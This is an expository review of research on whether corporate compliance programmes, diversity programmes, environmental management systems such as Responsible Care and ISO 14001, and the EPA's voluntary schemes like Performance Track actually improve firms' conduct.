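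Parker and Nielsen regard discipline as a good test of whether a firm takes its own rules seriously. Almost nine in ten large businesses said they had disciplined nobody for breaking the policy in five years. A single firm might say this because its employees never broke the policy, but it is hard to believe that so many firms had no breach worth punishing.

Firms that the ACCC had investigated in the previous six years had more compliance system elements in every group except complaints handling, after allowing for size and industry. Firms whose cases also ended with an order or agreement to set up or improve a compliance system had still more elements in the measurement and discipline group, which is the hardest to put in place. This helps explain the trouble with violation records, because the firms with the fullest systems were often those the regulator had already suspected of breaking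 the law.

### Do fuller programmes go with better conduct?

*Ethical Compliance Programs and Corporate Illegality*, by Marie McKendall, Beverly DeMarr and Catherine Jones-Rikkers (2002), is one of the studies that van Rooij and Rorie cite for the doubts about compliance programmes. It tested the assumption behind the US Sentencing Guidelines by comparing large firms' ethics programmes with their violations of workplace safety law, and found no sign that the programmes reduced violations. Cosmetic programmes would be expected to produce this result. But safety inspectors often visit because of an accident or a worker's complaint, so a programme that encouraged workers to speak up could have made workplaces safer without reducing recorded violations. The study is stronger evidence against a large benefit than against a small one.

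Parker and Nielsen asked firms about themselves instead of using official records. They asked 21 questions about formal systems and how far respondents agreed with 14 statements about what managers did in practice, such as whether news of compliance problems quickly reached people who could act on it. Firms with more of the formal systems scored higher on the statements. Using the same data, they also found that firms that scored higher on the statements complied better with the law.

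They concluded that a regulator can reasonably treat formal systems as a sign of good management when it sets standards for business in general, though not when it judges an individual firm. The argument has two links, from formal systems to management and from management to compliance, and two positive correlations do not guarantee a third. If the first correlation is a and the second is b, the correlation between formal systems and compliance can lie anywhere in the range

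ab ± √((1 − a²)(1 − b²)).

If the two links had correlations of 0.6 and 0.3, which are invented values, the correlation between the first and last variables could be anywhere from −0.58 to 0.94. The true figure is probably positive, but the two links alone do not establish that. The survey also relied on firms' reports about themselves at a single point in time, and a respondent who flattered the firm on one question may have done so on the others. Parker and Nielsen could not tell whether compliance systems improve management or well-managed firms build better systems.

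They found that firms whose managers held values that favoured compliance were no more likely than others to have all four groups of the formal system in place. Managers' actions were a much better guide, which counts against judging a firm by its stated principles.

Court documents from a price-fixing case among fire protection companies in Queensland show how firms can have real training programmes, with plenty of evidence to give an inspector, and still not train the people who need it. In late 1995 a lawyer for Tyco, which owned two of the companies, gave competition law training to its managers in Brisbane. One manager who was attending the cartel's meetings missed the training and kept going to the meetings until May 1997. Nobody at Tyco had made sure that all managers attended the training, and those who did attend did not tell the lawyer what they had been doing. A third company in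 the cartel had manuals, seminars and a computer course, but none of its three managers in the cartel took any of this training while the cartel was running.

Coglianese and Nash draw a similar conclusion from their wider review. A management system can help a firm identify its legal duties, assign them, track progress and correct mistakes. In a large organisation, they argue, compliance generally also requires suitable attitudes among managers, a supportive culture and information technology that goes beyond the checklist. They say more research is needed on the conditions under which these systems work best and which features matter most. The modest effects they report are therefore an overall judgement on varied studies, which a regulator could not use to estimate the effect at a particular firm.

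*The Ethics “Fix”*, published by Ethical Systems, describes a 2014 study in which Ann Tenbrunsel and her colleagues surveyed 974 employees of for-profit organisations. They found that formal measures such as ethics training and advice hotlines predicted less deception only where employees were under strong informal pressure to break ethical standards. Where informal norms were already good, the formal measures added little. This fits Krawiec's prediction that honest firms would waste money on compliance structures, but it seems to conflict with the idea that a compliance system needs a good culture to work.

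The two findings may concern different kinds of misconduct. An ethics course can't prevent much deception if employees rarely deceive anyone. But many legal violations involve no deception. For example, a plant may miss an inspection because nobody knew it was due. A checklist can prevent that even at a very honest firm, if managers give people time to follow it.

### Diversity programmes and the person in charge

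A study of diversity programmes handles the measurement problem better than the research on violations does. Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly (2006), in *Best Practices or Best Guesses?*, examined whether seven common programmes changed who became a manager at 708 private US workplaces between 1971 and 2002. They used the figures on workforce race and sex that larger private employers and many federal contractors must report to the government every year. These figures don't depend on complaints, so encouraging complaints cannot make a programme's results look worse.

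The researchers interviewed personnel managers to learn when each workplace had adopted each programme, and matched the dates to the annual reports. They then used a fixed-effects model to compare each workplace with itself over time, adjusting for changes that affected all workplaces in a given year. A programme therefore could not appear effective just because the workplaces that adopted it had always been friendlier to women. The researchers also adjusted for lawsuits, discrimination charges and government reviews, since these might prompt an employer both to adopt a programme and to promote more women.

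The outcome was the odds that a manager came from a given group, meaning the number of managers in the group divided by the number outside it. The table gives the average change in these odds while a programme was in place, leaving out changes that were not statistically significant.

| Programme | White women | Black women | Black men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affirmative action plan | +9% | No clear change | +4% |
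| Diversity committee | +19% | +27% | +12% |
| Full-time diversity staff | +11% | +13% | +14% |
| Diversity training | No clear change | −7% | No clear change |
| Diversity evaluations of managers | +6% | No clear change | −8% |
| Networking programmes | +8% | No clear change | −9% |
| Mentoring programmes | No clear change | +24% | No clear change |

The first three programmes, which all make somebody responsible for progress, produced the broadest gains, though these were small in absolute terms. At workplaces that set up a committee, the estimated share of managers who were white women rose from 23% to 26.2%, and the share who were black women from 1.4% to 1.8%. Training had no measurable benefit on average, yet by 2002 it was twice as common as committees and more than three times as common as full-time diversity staff.

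Diversity training, mentoring and manager evaluations had better results at workplaces with a plan, committee or staff member responsible for diversity. Training had no clear effect on white women's chances of being managers at workplaces without one of these structures, and did significantly better at workplaces with one. Mentoring raised black women's odds by about 35% where such a structure existed and had no clear effect elsewhere. Evaluating managers on diversity was followed by a 34% rise in the odds that a manager was a white man, but only at workplaces without such a structure.

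Kalev and colleagues attribute the pattern to decoupling. When everyone shares responsibility for a goal but it is nobody's main job, line managers drop it as soon as it competes with production targets. Regular progress checks by a designated person or committee make it harder for managers to drop the goal.

The results don't prove that a committee caused the change. A new chief executive might set one up and promote more women for the same reason, and those promotions would look like the committee's effect in a model that removes only permanent differences between workplaces. Employers are unlikely to have produced the results by relabelling ordinary jobs as management to improve their reports, because the results were the same when the researchers dropped the few workplaces with sudden jumps. The reports also put supervisors' immediate superiors and top executives in the same category,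 so the gains may have stopped at the lower ranks of management.

Another limitation is that the study measured how many managers were women, which does not establish whether an employer discriminated. The study supports the claim that assigning responsibility changes what an organisation does, but it does not show that doing so prevents violations.

Affirmative action plans are particularly relevant to regulators because they are a form of management-based regulation. Since 1971 the US government has required its contractors to review their workforces every year, set goals and timetables, and assign the work to an official with authority, resources and access to top management. The plans produced modest gains, although 7% of the contractors in the sample had never written one. In an earlier study of 3,091 contractors, Jonathan Leonard found that employers almost never met the goals in their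 plans, but the goals still had positive effects on hiring. A regulator that treated every missed goal as evidence of a cosmetic plan would have misjudged many of these employers.

After an affirmative action compliance review, the odds also rose by about 8% for both white women and black men, regardless of which programmes the employer had. Holding a government contract did not by itself have this benefit.

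Kalev and Dobbin later studied more than 800 firms. In *How Firms Turn Middle Managers into Diversity Leaders*, they report that "paper" policies often had adverse effects, while taskforces, mentoring and recruitment programmes led by managers did much to diversify management. These results support the earlier pattern, but they are only partly independent confirmation because Kalev and Dobbin were two of the three original researchers.

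### What a regulator could see in the documents

The studies most strongly support putting someone in charge who has authority over the result. A regulator can check part of this from documents. An organisation chart shows whom the compliance officer reports to, and a job description shows what the officer may decide, but neither shows whether other managers listen. Records of decisions that the officer changed or blocked would be better evidence, because to fake them a firm would have to invent both the dispute and its consequences.

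It can be hard to tell from paperwork whether a company even has a full-time compliance officer. Parker and Nielsen describe an Australian case against the mortgage lender Wizard, in which the company's letters and its executives' initial evidence gave the judge the impression that a full-time compliance officer was supervising a new programme. Cross-examination revealed that compliance was only part of the job of the head of risk management, who had no legal qualifications. Wizard said its programme was set out in a written document but never gave the document to the court.

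Resources are easier to check, because payrolls and budgets record them. Among the Australian firms that answered a question about staffing, 13.8% had nobody working on competition and consumer law compliance, and another 45.2% had less than one full-time post. Some of these firms probably had general compliance staff who also covered this law. Still, firms with more compliance employees scored higher on what their managers did in practice. A budget can show that a firm spent too little, but a large budget is weaker evidence that the programme works, because a firm can spend it all on training that changes nothing.

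A regulator can look for evidence of managers' commitment in the firm's records, such as what happened after an employee raised a concern, or whether a senior person who broke the policy was punished as severely as a junior one. A written statement of commitment doesn't show that managers are committed, because it takes almost no effort to write. Training attendance lists are useful if the regulator compares them with the list of people whose jobs expose them to the risk. In the Queensland cartel, this comparison would have identified the managers who mattered, whereas the total number of people trained would not.

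Pay is the easiest of these for a regulator to check, because bonus formulas are normally in writing. A regulator can see whether a manager loses money when a violation comes to light, or collects the full bonus long before anyone could discover it. There is much less direct evidence that linking pay to compliance works than there is for assigning responsibility. Only 13% of the firms in Parker and Nielsen's study included compliance among the performance indicators for individual employees. The closest test in Kalev and colleagues' study was the evaluation of managers on diversity, which had mixed results and worked badly where nobody was in charge. Kalev and colleagues did not measure whether those evaluations affected pay.

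An outside audit of the programme could in principle check all of this for the regulator. Parker (2003), in *Regulator-required Corporate Compliance Program Audits*, examined audits that Australian companies had to commission under settlements with regulators over alleged breaches of the law. She found that the audits were mainly useful as management reviews that led companies to comply better, and questioned whether they could adequately assure regulators that the programmes were working.

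## Do environmental management systems reduce pollution?

An environmental management system (EMS) reduces pollution at some firms, but neither a certificate nor membership of an industry programme is a reliable sign that it has done so. Economists have looked especially closely at Responsible Care, the US chemical industry's own programme. Its members cut toxic emissions no faster than other chemical firms, and by one estimate joining made their pollution worse. Studies of the EMS standard ISO 14001 have found better results, but it is hard to tell how much of the improvement comes from the system and how much from the kind of firm that chooses to adopt one.

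Researchers can test for an outcome gap more directly here than in most fields because they can measure pollution. Under the 1986 disclosure law, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has collected figures on toxic releases from larger manufacturing plants since 1987 in its Toxics Release Inventory. Plants must report their releases even if nobody has complained and no inspector has visited, which avoids much of the trouble with counting violations. But plants supply their own figures, so one that keeps careful records may appear to pollute more than one that doesn't.

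### What does an ISO 14001 certificate show?

To earn the certificate, a firm must have the whole EMS cycle in place, from a written policy to a review by its top managers. According to Delmas's *The diffusion of environmental management standards* (2002), an auditor examines the firm at the start and visits five more times during the three years the certificate is valid.

These auditors are looking for a practice gap. As Coglianese and Nash explain in *Bolstering Private-Sector Environmental Management* (2001), the standard requires strict consistency between what a firm says it will do about its environmental impact and what it does, but it doesn't require any particular level of emissions. The firm must commit to obeying environmental law, but its system only has to be designed to work towards that goal, so a firm can hold the certificate without fully complying with the law.

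Suppose one paint factory emits 500 tonnes of solvent a year and plans to cut that by 1%, while another emits 50 tonnes and plans to cut it by 10%. If they follow their plans, both can earn the certificate, and a customer who sees only the certificate cannot tell which factory emits ten times as much. The European Union's Eco-Management and Audit Scheme (EMAS) gives outsiders more information, because firms must also publish an environmental statement checked by an outside verifier, but it doesn't set a level of emissions either.

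Delmas reports estimates that certification costs from under $50,000 for a small firm to more than $200,000 for a large one, not counting the cost of any changes the firm has to make. Darnall and Kim (2012), in *Which Types of Environmental Management Systems Are Related to Greater Environmental Improvements?*, argue that firms willing to pay this are likely to be more committed to their systems. But a firm may also pay to keep a large customer that insists on the certificate, and in that case its spending is not evidence of commitment to the system.

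### Responsible Care and the toxic release figures

The Chemical Manufacturers Association, the industry's main US trade body, launched a programme called Responsible Care in October 1989 and made it a condition of membership. An accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people in 1984, and over the 1980s the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% to 14%. Most people did not distinguish one chemical company from another, so each firm's reputation depended on how its competitors behaved.

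King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, describe six codes containing more than 100 management practices, none of which sets a level of performance. Under the pollution prevention code, firms are to keep reducing waste and releases, but each firm decides by how much. This leaves an adoption gap, since a firm could comply by using less office paper without reducing its main source of pollution. One of the association's board members called its approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Members assessed their own progress each year and sent the association a report signed by the chief executive, but no outsider had to verify it, and the association had never expelled a member for falling short.

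King and Lenox set out two opposing predictions. Members might improve faster because they would learn from each other, absorb new norms and feel embarrassed to lag behind their peers. Or membership might hide the bad firms among the good ones, so that outsiders could no longer tell which to press, and firms under less pressure might make less effort.

To find out, they assembled data on 3,606 chemical plants belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. Adding up pounds of pollution would treat all chemicals as equally harmful, so they weighted each one by its reportable quantity, which is the size of accidental spill that triggers emergency reporting:

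weighted emissions = sum over all chemicals of (pounds released ÷ reportable quantity).

Because arsenic has a reportable quantity of one pound, a pound of it counts as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. King and Lenox then predicted each plant's emissions from its number of employees and its narrow branch of the industry, and scored the plant by how far its emissions were above or below the prediction.

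In a standard regression, members improved their scores more slowly than non-members. The difference was statistically significant but small, at 0.045 points a year on a scale where yearly changes had a standard deviation of about 0.4. A fixed-effects model gave an estimate in the same direction that was not statistically significant. That estimate is weak evidence either way, because it relies only on firms that joined or left between 1990 and 1996, and membership grew only from 130 firms to 160.

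King and Lenox also compared total weighted emissions before and after Responsible Care began. From 1990, non-members' yearly rate of reduction rose by about 11 percentage points, and members' by only about 2. The difference was similar when they compared each firm only with itself. They suggest that the programme may have shifted the attention of campaigners and others towards non-members. If so, non-members improved partly because of Responsible Care, and comparing the two groups understates its effect.

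The industry as a whole cut its weighted emissions by nearly half over the decade. A typical member could therefore truthfully announce large reductions under Responsible Care, even if it would have made them anyway.

### Who joins, and how that distorts the comparison

King and Lenox found that firms with high emissions for their size and sector were more likely to join, as were larger and better-known firms. This self-selection can make a useless programme look effective, because dirty plants often improve faster than clean ones while they still have cheap fixes available.

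Suppose that 100 dirty plants each emit 100 tonnes a year and will cut their emissions by 10% whatever happens, while 100 clean plants each emit 20 tonnes a year and will cut theirs by 2%. A programme that has no effect on emissions attracts 80 of the dirty plants and 20 of the clean ones.

| Group | Emissions before (tonnes) | Emissions after (tonnes) | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | 8,400 | 7,592 | 9.6% |
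| Non-members | 3,600 | 3,368 | 6.4% |

Members appear to have improved 50% faster than non-members. Self-selection can also hide a real benefit, as in the earlier example of troubled firms adopting compliance programmes. That would happen here if firms joined because their pollution was unusually hard to reduce.

Fixed effects can't correct for changes in a firm's circumstances that coincide with its joining. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, therefore used instrumental variables, which affect a firm's chance of joining but have no other connection with pollution at the plant under study.

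Their main instruments come from a firm's other plants. They give the example of Dow Chemical, which might come under local pressure to clean up a plant in New Jersey. Joining Responsible Care would then cost Dow little extra, since it has to make the improvements anyway. Once Dow joins, its Louisiana plant becomes a member too, for reasons unrelated to Louisiana. If many such plants pollute less than similar plants outside the programme, the programme is probably the cause.

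The method fails if pressure in New Jersey affects Louisiana other than through the programme. Dow's engineers might apply in Louisiana what they learned in New Jersey, which would make the programme look better than it is. Or the company might spend its whole environmental budget in New Jersey, which would make the programme look worse. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger ran statistical checks on their instruments, but such checks cannot rule out every effect like these.

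In data on 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001, membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by an estimated 15.9% compared with similar plants owned by non-members. The average plant was cutting its pollution by 4% a year, so the increase would cancel more than three years of progress. Pollution relative to plant size rose by 15.1%, which suggests that the increase was not simply due to members' plants growing.

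The exact figure deserves some caution. In an earlier draft with fewer plants, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, the same two economists found no average effect in most of their models and an increase in pollution of 7% to 9% in several. Neither version found that membership reduced pollution on average. Comparing the draft's methods also suggested that the firms that joined were mainly those that found pollution harder to cut. If so, an uncorrected comparison would make the programme look less effective than it was, but the corrected estimates still showed no benefit.

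### Fewer accidents, but no clear gain from outside audits

The same economists reached a much more favourable conclusion about accidents. In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (2013), Finger and Gamper-Rabindran studied 2,963 chemical plants over the same years and estimated that Responsible Care prevented 2.99 accidents per 100 plants a year, a fall of 69.3%. When they instead matched members with non-members that were similarly likely to join, the estimate was only 0.66 per 100 plants, a fall of about 15% if the underlying accident rate was the same in both calculations.

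The estimated fall in process safety accidents and accidents involving breaches of the programme's codes is 5.75 per 100 plants, which is larger than the estimated fall in all accidents. These two estimates cannot both be exact unless other accidents became more common. The evidence is therefore stronger for the direction of the effect than for its size.

The difference may depend on who is harmed. An explosion can wreck a firm's own equipment, injure its workers and stop production, so managers have reason to use any good advice in a safety code. Routine emissions mostly harm people outside the factory, so managers have less reason to reduce them. A programme without penalties may help firms that already want to solve a problem but do little to motivate those that don't.

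Both pairs of researchers thought that the lack of outside checks might explain the disappointing results on pollution. From 2005 the association required its members to obtain third-party certification, which let economists test that idea. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and compared members with other chemical plants before and after the change. It found no discernible effect on emissions on average. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic) made a similar comparison across 1,136 facilities and found no statistically significant effect on accidents.

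A small benefit could still have gone undetected, especially for accidents, which are rare. But these results count against the idea that adding an auditor is enough to make a paper programme work. An auditor who checks that a plant follows its management system can approve the plant every year without checking whether its emissions have fallen.

The association, now called the American Chemistry Council, still runs the programme and says that nearly 1,200 facilities undergo third-party audits. Its emissions figures are hard to interpret. *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2024) reported that members' hazardous air pollutants had risen 2% since 2017, while the number of facilities reporting them had risen 14%. The 2025 edition reports a 6% fall since 2017. For sulphur oxides, the council switched from reporting a 45% fall in emissions to reporting a 39% fall in emissions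 per unit of production, which can fall even when a firm's total emissions rise. Without figures for comparable non-members, none of these changes shows what the programme achieved.

### Do ISO 14001 firms comply better?

The results for ISO 14001 look better. Potoski and Prakash's *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance* (2005) analysed about 3,700 US facilities and found that adopting the standard improved compliance with government regulations. Their later book, *The Voluntary Environmentalists* (2006), reports that certified facilities also pollute less on average. They describe ISO 14001 as a "green club", whose members share a good reputation that each would struggle to earn alone.

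Self-selection could have produced both results. Delmas found that American companies feared certification because an audit might uncover violations that regulators could then use against them. The United States had only 636 of the world's 14,106 certified facilities in December 1999. A company that suspected it was breaking the law had good reason to avoid certification, so the facilities that sought it in those years were probably more law-abiding to begin with.

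Potoski and Prakash address this problem in their book with treatment-effects models, which estimate a facility's decision to join and its later performance together, and allow for unmeasured traits that influence both. These models improve on a simple comparison, but their results depend on how well they describe why facilities join.

Compliance records also omit violations that nobody finds, and Darnall and Kim cite an estimate that 98% of the US facilities covered by environmental regulation are never inspected. Some states and the EPA promised to inspect firms less often as a reward for having an EMS, so these firms could have fewer recorded violations without behaving any better.

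Darnall and Kim used a 2003 survey of 4,187 managers at manufacturing plants in seven countries instead of official records. They sorted the plants by whether they had a certified system, a complete but uncertified one, or only some of the usual parts. All three groups reported environmental improvements, and certified plants reported them across a wider range of impacts, such as waste water, solid waste and air pollution. Like Potoski and Prakash, they used a two-stage model to allow for selection.

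Darnall and Kim's respondents were the managers responsible for environmental matters at each plant, who were in effect rating their own work. They reply that the same managers usually supply the figures in government databases too. That is fair, but it is easier to tick "decreased" on a survey that looks anonymous than to invent a number of pounds for a legally required report. The survey supports the claim that certified plants work on more problems, but it is weaker evidence of how much pollution they prevent.

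### What happens when the law requires a plan?

Most evidence on ISO 14001 comes from firms that wanted a management system. Coglianese and Nash pointed out in 2001 that researchers knew far less about firms without that commitment, the ones a regulator worries about most. They feared that a firm forced to adopt a system might choose trivial goals, or set ambitious ones and then not fund them.

Several US states had already tried a similar test, with planning laws like the one in Massachusetts. In *Are Management-Based Regulations Effective?* (2007), Lori Bennear compared manufacturing plants covered by these laws with plants elsewhere. She found that the covered plants cut their toxic releases more and were more likely to take steps to prevent pollution at its source.

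This is some of the best evidence that planning itself can help, because individual plants did not volunteer. Selection could still occur among states, since a legislature that passes a planning law may also fund more inspectors or represent voters who care more about pollution. The outcome is again what plants report, so a law that made managers study their chemicals more closely could have changed their reporting as well as their releases.

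Bennear's result is hard to reconcile with the idea that firms plan only when they already intend to improve. The planning laws differed from Responsible Care in ways that might explain why they did better. They required a plant to examine its own use of toxic chemicals, which is what has to change, whereas a member of Responsible Care could make progress on many codes without doing so. The government, not a trade association, backed the requirement.

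### The same certificate on different kinds of firm

An average effect can hide large differences between firms. If half of all certified plants use their systems seriously and cut emissions by 10%, while the other half change nothing, the average cut will be 5%, even though no plant cut its emissions by that amount. A study with a different mix of plants could find a large benefit or none, which may explain part of the disagreement in this field.

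Christmann and Taylor (2005), in *Firm Self-Regulation Through International Certifiable Standards*, found such differences among ISO-certified firms in China. How far these firms chose to comply with the standard depended on what their customers wanted, how closely customers monitored them, the penalties they expected from customers and their own ability to comply. Customers recognised copies and imposed sanctions, as the authorities did in the earlier model.

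In *Decoupling of Standard Implementation from Certification* (2011), Deepa Aravind and Petra Christmann then examined whether these differences affected environmental performance. They grouped ISO 14001-certified facilities by how much effort each had put into implementing the standard. Certified facilities that had invested little time or money in maintaining and updating their systems did not perform significantly differently from facilities with no certificate.

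In *Corporate Greening Through ISO 14001* (2007), Olivier Boiral drew on interviews to describe a "ritual integration" of the standard at organisations that faced strong outside pressure to adopt it but involved few employees in running it. He later interviewed 189 managers and other employees about ISO 14001 and ISO 9001, a similar standard for quality management. They criticised, among other things, excessive bureaucracy, little continuity in assessing improvements, and outside audits that lacked rigour. Such interviews cannot establish how common these problems are, but they help to explain how a firm can pass its audits with a system that few of its staff use.

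Responsible Care produced the same range of responses. Coglianese and Nash describe research on companies that had all adopted the programme's codes. Managers at some companies called the programme mainly a paperwork exercise that needed little training or attention from senior staff, while others said it had made them rethink nearly every part of their business.

### What makes a firm use its system?

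At Louisiana-Pacific, a large maker of building products, the environmental management system involved workers on the factory floor. After the EPA sued the company over unlawful air emissions and began to suspect that managers had tampered with pollution controls, the company hired a corporate environmental manager, Elizabeth Smith. According to Coglianese and Nash, she put an environmental manager in every plant, with a reporting line up to the board. Teams of hourly workers went through their plant's permits, identified the jobs that determined whether it complied, and wrote the operating procedures for those jobs. They also drew up consequences for anyone who ignored the procedures.

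Workers at the company's plant in Hines, Oregon, began making fibreboard from wood shavings that the company had previously paid to throw away. This is a single case with no comparison group, and much of the evidence comes from the company's own managers. But the changes began with a threat of prosecution, and an inspector could see them in people's daily work.

Surveys of certified firms likewise suggest that integrating the system into daily work matters. Todaro, Testa and colleagues (2019), in *Antecedents of environmental management system internalization*, call this internalisation, and cite several earlier studies in which certified systems brought visible environmental improvements only once firms had internalised them. They surveyed 457 European companies with ISO 14001 or EMAS to learn what encourages it. Firms internalised their systems more when managers believed that local communities,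 customers and other outsiders cared about the firm's environmental impact, and when managers themselves cared about the environment.

Many European governments offer simpler procedures or fewer obligations to firms with a certified system. Earlier research had found that this regulatory relief persuades firms to adopt a system, but Todaro and colleagues found that it did not lead them to use it more thoroughly. This resembles Krawiec's argument about compliance programmes, because rewarding firms for having a system attracts firms that want to have one, whether or not they intend to use it thoroughly. However, the survey relies on managers' opinions at one point in time, so it is better at showing which attitudes go together than what caused them.

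Pressure from customers can lead firms to adopt an environmental management system only symbolically or to put it to real use. Todaro and colleagues cite a study in which pressure from clients and trade associations led to symbolic adoption, while pressure from shareholders, suppliers and banks led to real use. That seems to contradict Christmann and Taylor, who found that customers influenced how well Chinese firms complied. Both findings could hold if customers differ in what they ask for. A supplier has a reason to get a certificate as cheaply as possible if the customer only wants to see one, but it has a reason to make the system work if the customer visits the factory, checks the results and may take its business elsewhere.

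Government sanctions can have the same effect. King and Lenox contrast Responsible Care with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, through which US nuclear operators inspect each other. The political scientist Joseph Rees judged the institute highly successful in reducing the risk of accidents. It could rely on the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which Rees called the "regulatory gorilla in the closet". The institute twice passed its critical assessment of a member to the Commission, and in one case the Commission ordered a shutdown. The nuclear industry also had fewer companies and less competition than the chemical industry, so the threat of sanctions may not explain all of the difference.

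Coglianese and Nash warned in 2001 against relaxing ordinary regulation for firms with an EMS, because the need to comply with that regulation was one of the main reasons managers adopted the system. If fear of penalties helps make an EMS work, an agency that removes the penalties as a reward for adopting the system may weaken it.

King and Lenox conclude that a programme probably needs sanctions from "informed outsiders", who are independent of the industry and know how each firm is performing. An ISO auditor may be independent but not informed, because the audit does not require a judgement on emissions. Information about performance can be harder to get than independence. King and Lenox could test Responsible Care only because US chemical plants have to report their releases, and they note that a similar study would be almost impossible in many other industries.

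## What happened when regulators negotiated with the firms they regulate?

US regulators who offered firms lighter oversight in return for promises of good management could rarely show that the firms then did better than others. Some factories that promised to police themselves did improve, mainly where inspectors kept watching them closely and nobody had threatened them into making the promise.

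Krawiec uses the term "negotiated governance" for regulation in which firms help to set, interpret or apply the rules that bind them. She expected it to fail because firms and their advisers would fill the gaps in vague laws to suit themselves. Its supporters knew that firms might exploit it and offered a response to that problem.

### The case for cooperation

Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite gave the best-known version in *Responsive Regulation* (1992). A regulator that always punishes makes firms defensive, so they hide information, contest every fine and do no more than the rules demand. But firms that never meant to comply will exploit a regulator that relies only on persuasion. Ayres and Braithwaite recommend starting with persuasion and escalating only when a firm doesn't respond. They draw the measures as a pyramid, with persuasion at the base, followed by warning letters, civil penalties,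 criminal penalties and, at the tip, the loss of the firm's licence. Most cases should end near the base, because firms know that the regulator can escalate.

They also propose "enforced self-regulation", in which a firm writes its own rules and the regulator approves them and can punish breaches. To prevent cosy deals, they would give public interest groups the same information as the regulator, a place in the negotiations and the power to sue. That would partly answer Krawiec's complaint about the lack of public representation.

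Jody Freeman argued in *Collaborative Governance in the Administrative State* (1997) that agencies, firms and affected groups should solve problems together instead of bargaining over a rule and then fighting about it in court. They would treat each rule as provisional, share the work of monitoring it and revise it as they learned more.

In a 2001 essay in Issues in Science and Technology, Coglianese and Nash wrote that a firm's own environmental rules could cost less than government standards and lead to solutions that no official would have thought of. They added that employees might find these rules more reasonable and so be more willing to follow them.

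A small model, not taken from any of these authors, shows what the bargain relies on. A regulator gives a firm privileges worth G a year, such as faster permits, for as long as it believes that the firm is keeping its promises. Breaking them would save the firm S a year. Each year the regulator discovers a broken promise with probability p, fines the firm F and ends the privileges for good, after which the firm complies. The firm values a dollar next year at δ dollars today. Keeping its promises is then the firm's best choice if

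S ≤ p[F + Gδ/(1 − δ)].

The last term is the present value of the privileges the firm would lose. If G is $50,000, F is $550,000 and δ is 0.9, the bracket equals $1 million. If the regulator discovers 30% of broken promises each year, the firm will keep promises that cost it up to $300,000 a year. If the regulator discovers only 5%, the limit is $50,000. Cooperation can therefore work with little punishment, but it needs a lot of checking, and the programmes that regulators set up offered firms less checking as a reward.

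### Performance Track

The EPA launched the National Environmental Performance Track in 2000 and described it as its "flagship" voluntary programme. The agency pictured industrial facilities on a bell curve, with a few leaders at one end, a few laggards at the other and most in between. It expected that rewarding the leaders would let its inspectors spend more time on the laggards. It also expected ordinary facilities to try to earn the rewards, which would move the whole curve towards cleaner production.

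To join, a facility needed an environmental management system, a good compliance record and a community outreach programme. It also had to commit to four measurable improvements of its own choosing that went beyond its legal duties. In return, the EPA made it a low priority for routine inspections and encouraged the states to do the same. Members could also report less often, get more flexible air permits, renew water permits more quickly and store hazardous waste for longer. They received plaques for their offices, flags to fly outside their plants and invitations to meet senior officials.

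The EPA followed members' progress through their applications, annual reports and site visits, but it had never decided what counted as a top performer. An official who had overseen StarTrack, a New England forerunner of the programme, said the agency knew how to define bad performance but that ten people there would give ten views of good performance. The EPA planned a second, more demanding tier, but dropped the idea partly because it could not decide what to expect of members, and partly because some officials worried that a higher tier would imply the existing members were not at the top. A review by the RAND Corporation, a research institute, later concluded that facilities gained the benefits by being accepted, not by reaching any particular level of performance.

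In *Performance Track's Postmortem*, Coglianese and Nash (2014) tested whether members really were leaders. They analysed the membership data, examined how the EPA screened applicants, compared five members in detail with five similar non-members, and surveyed many facilities inside and outside the programme. The EPA partly funded the research, so its unfavourable conclusions are harder to attribute to hostility.

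Members seemed to be decent environmental performers, but there was little evidence that they outperformed similar facilities in their industries. The clearer difference was that members valued government recognition more and sought out officials and community groups more readily, so Coglianese and Nash call them "extroverts". Part of this difference arose because the EPA required outreach as a condition of joining.

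The study's five matched pairs are too few to show that the programme had no effect across hundreds of facilities, and some members may have made improvements they would otherwise have put off. In 2007 the EPA's Inspector General found that some but not all members had better-than-average environmental performance, and concluded that the agency could not show how the programme would achieve its goals. An EPA official replied that the review confirmed that members led their peers.

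### Why so few firms joined

Performance Track was also too small to noticeably improve environmental performance across regulated facilities as a whole. It admitted 783 facilities over its lifetime and had 547 when it ended in 2009. Five organisations accounted for 142 of those, including 37 facilities of the US Postal Service and 28 belonging to Forever Resorts. A 1998 study for the EPA had estimated that more than 100,000 facilities might qualify for StarTrack. If as many were eligible for Performance Track, fewer than 1% of them ever joined.

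Coglianese and Nash argue that this was almost inevitable. An agency that gives valuable privileges to selected firms has to justify them, so it asks more of applicants, which discourages firms from joining. If it asks for little, it can safely offer only minor privileges, and firms have less reason to join.

StarTrack had favoured strict checks. Its members had to audit their compliance and their management systems every year, send the results to regulators, publish a report on their performance and have an outside party certify the auditing every third year. The EPA's regional office wrote to 1,300 potential members, but by 1999 only 15 facilities were taking part, and managers complained about the cost and the lack of benefits. The EPA then chose a simpler design for Performance Track, which had 227 members by the end of its first year. In doing so, it gave up some of the outside checking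 it could have used to find out whether members deserved their status.

In December 2008 Lisa Jackson, soon to be nominated to run the EPA, told the *Philadelphia Inquirer* that Performance Track was "just one of those window-dressing programs that has little value". She closed it a few months after taking office. At least 15 states still had almost identical programmes in 2014.

### Project XL and the choice of baseline

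Project XL, which the EPA ran from 1995 to 2003, took negotiation further by letting an individual facility ask to be exempted from existing rules if it showed that it would achieve "superior environmental performance" in another way. The EPA then wrote a rule for that facility alone. The project lost most of its momentum within a few years.

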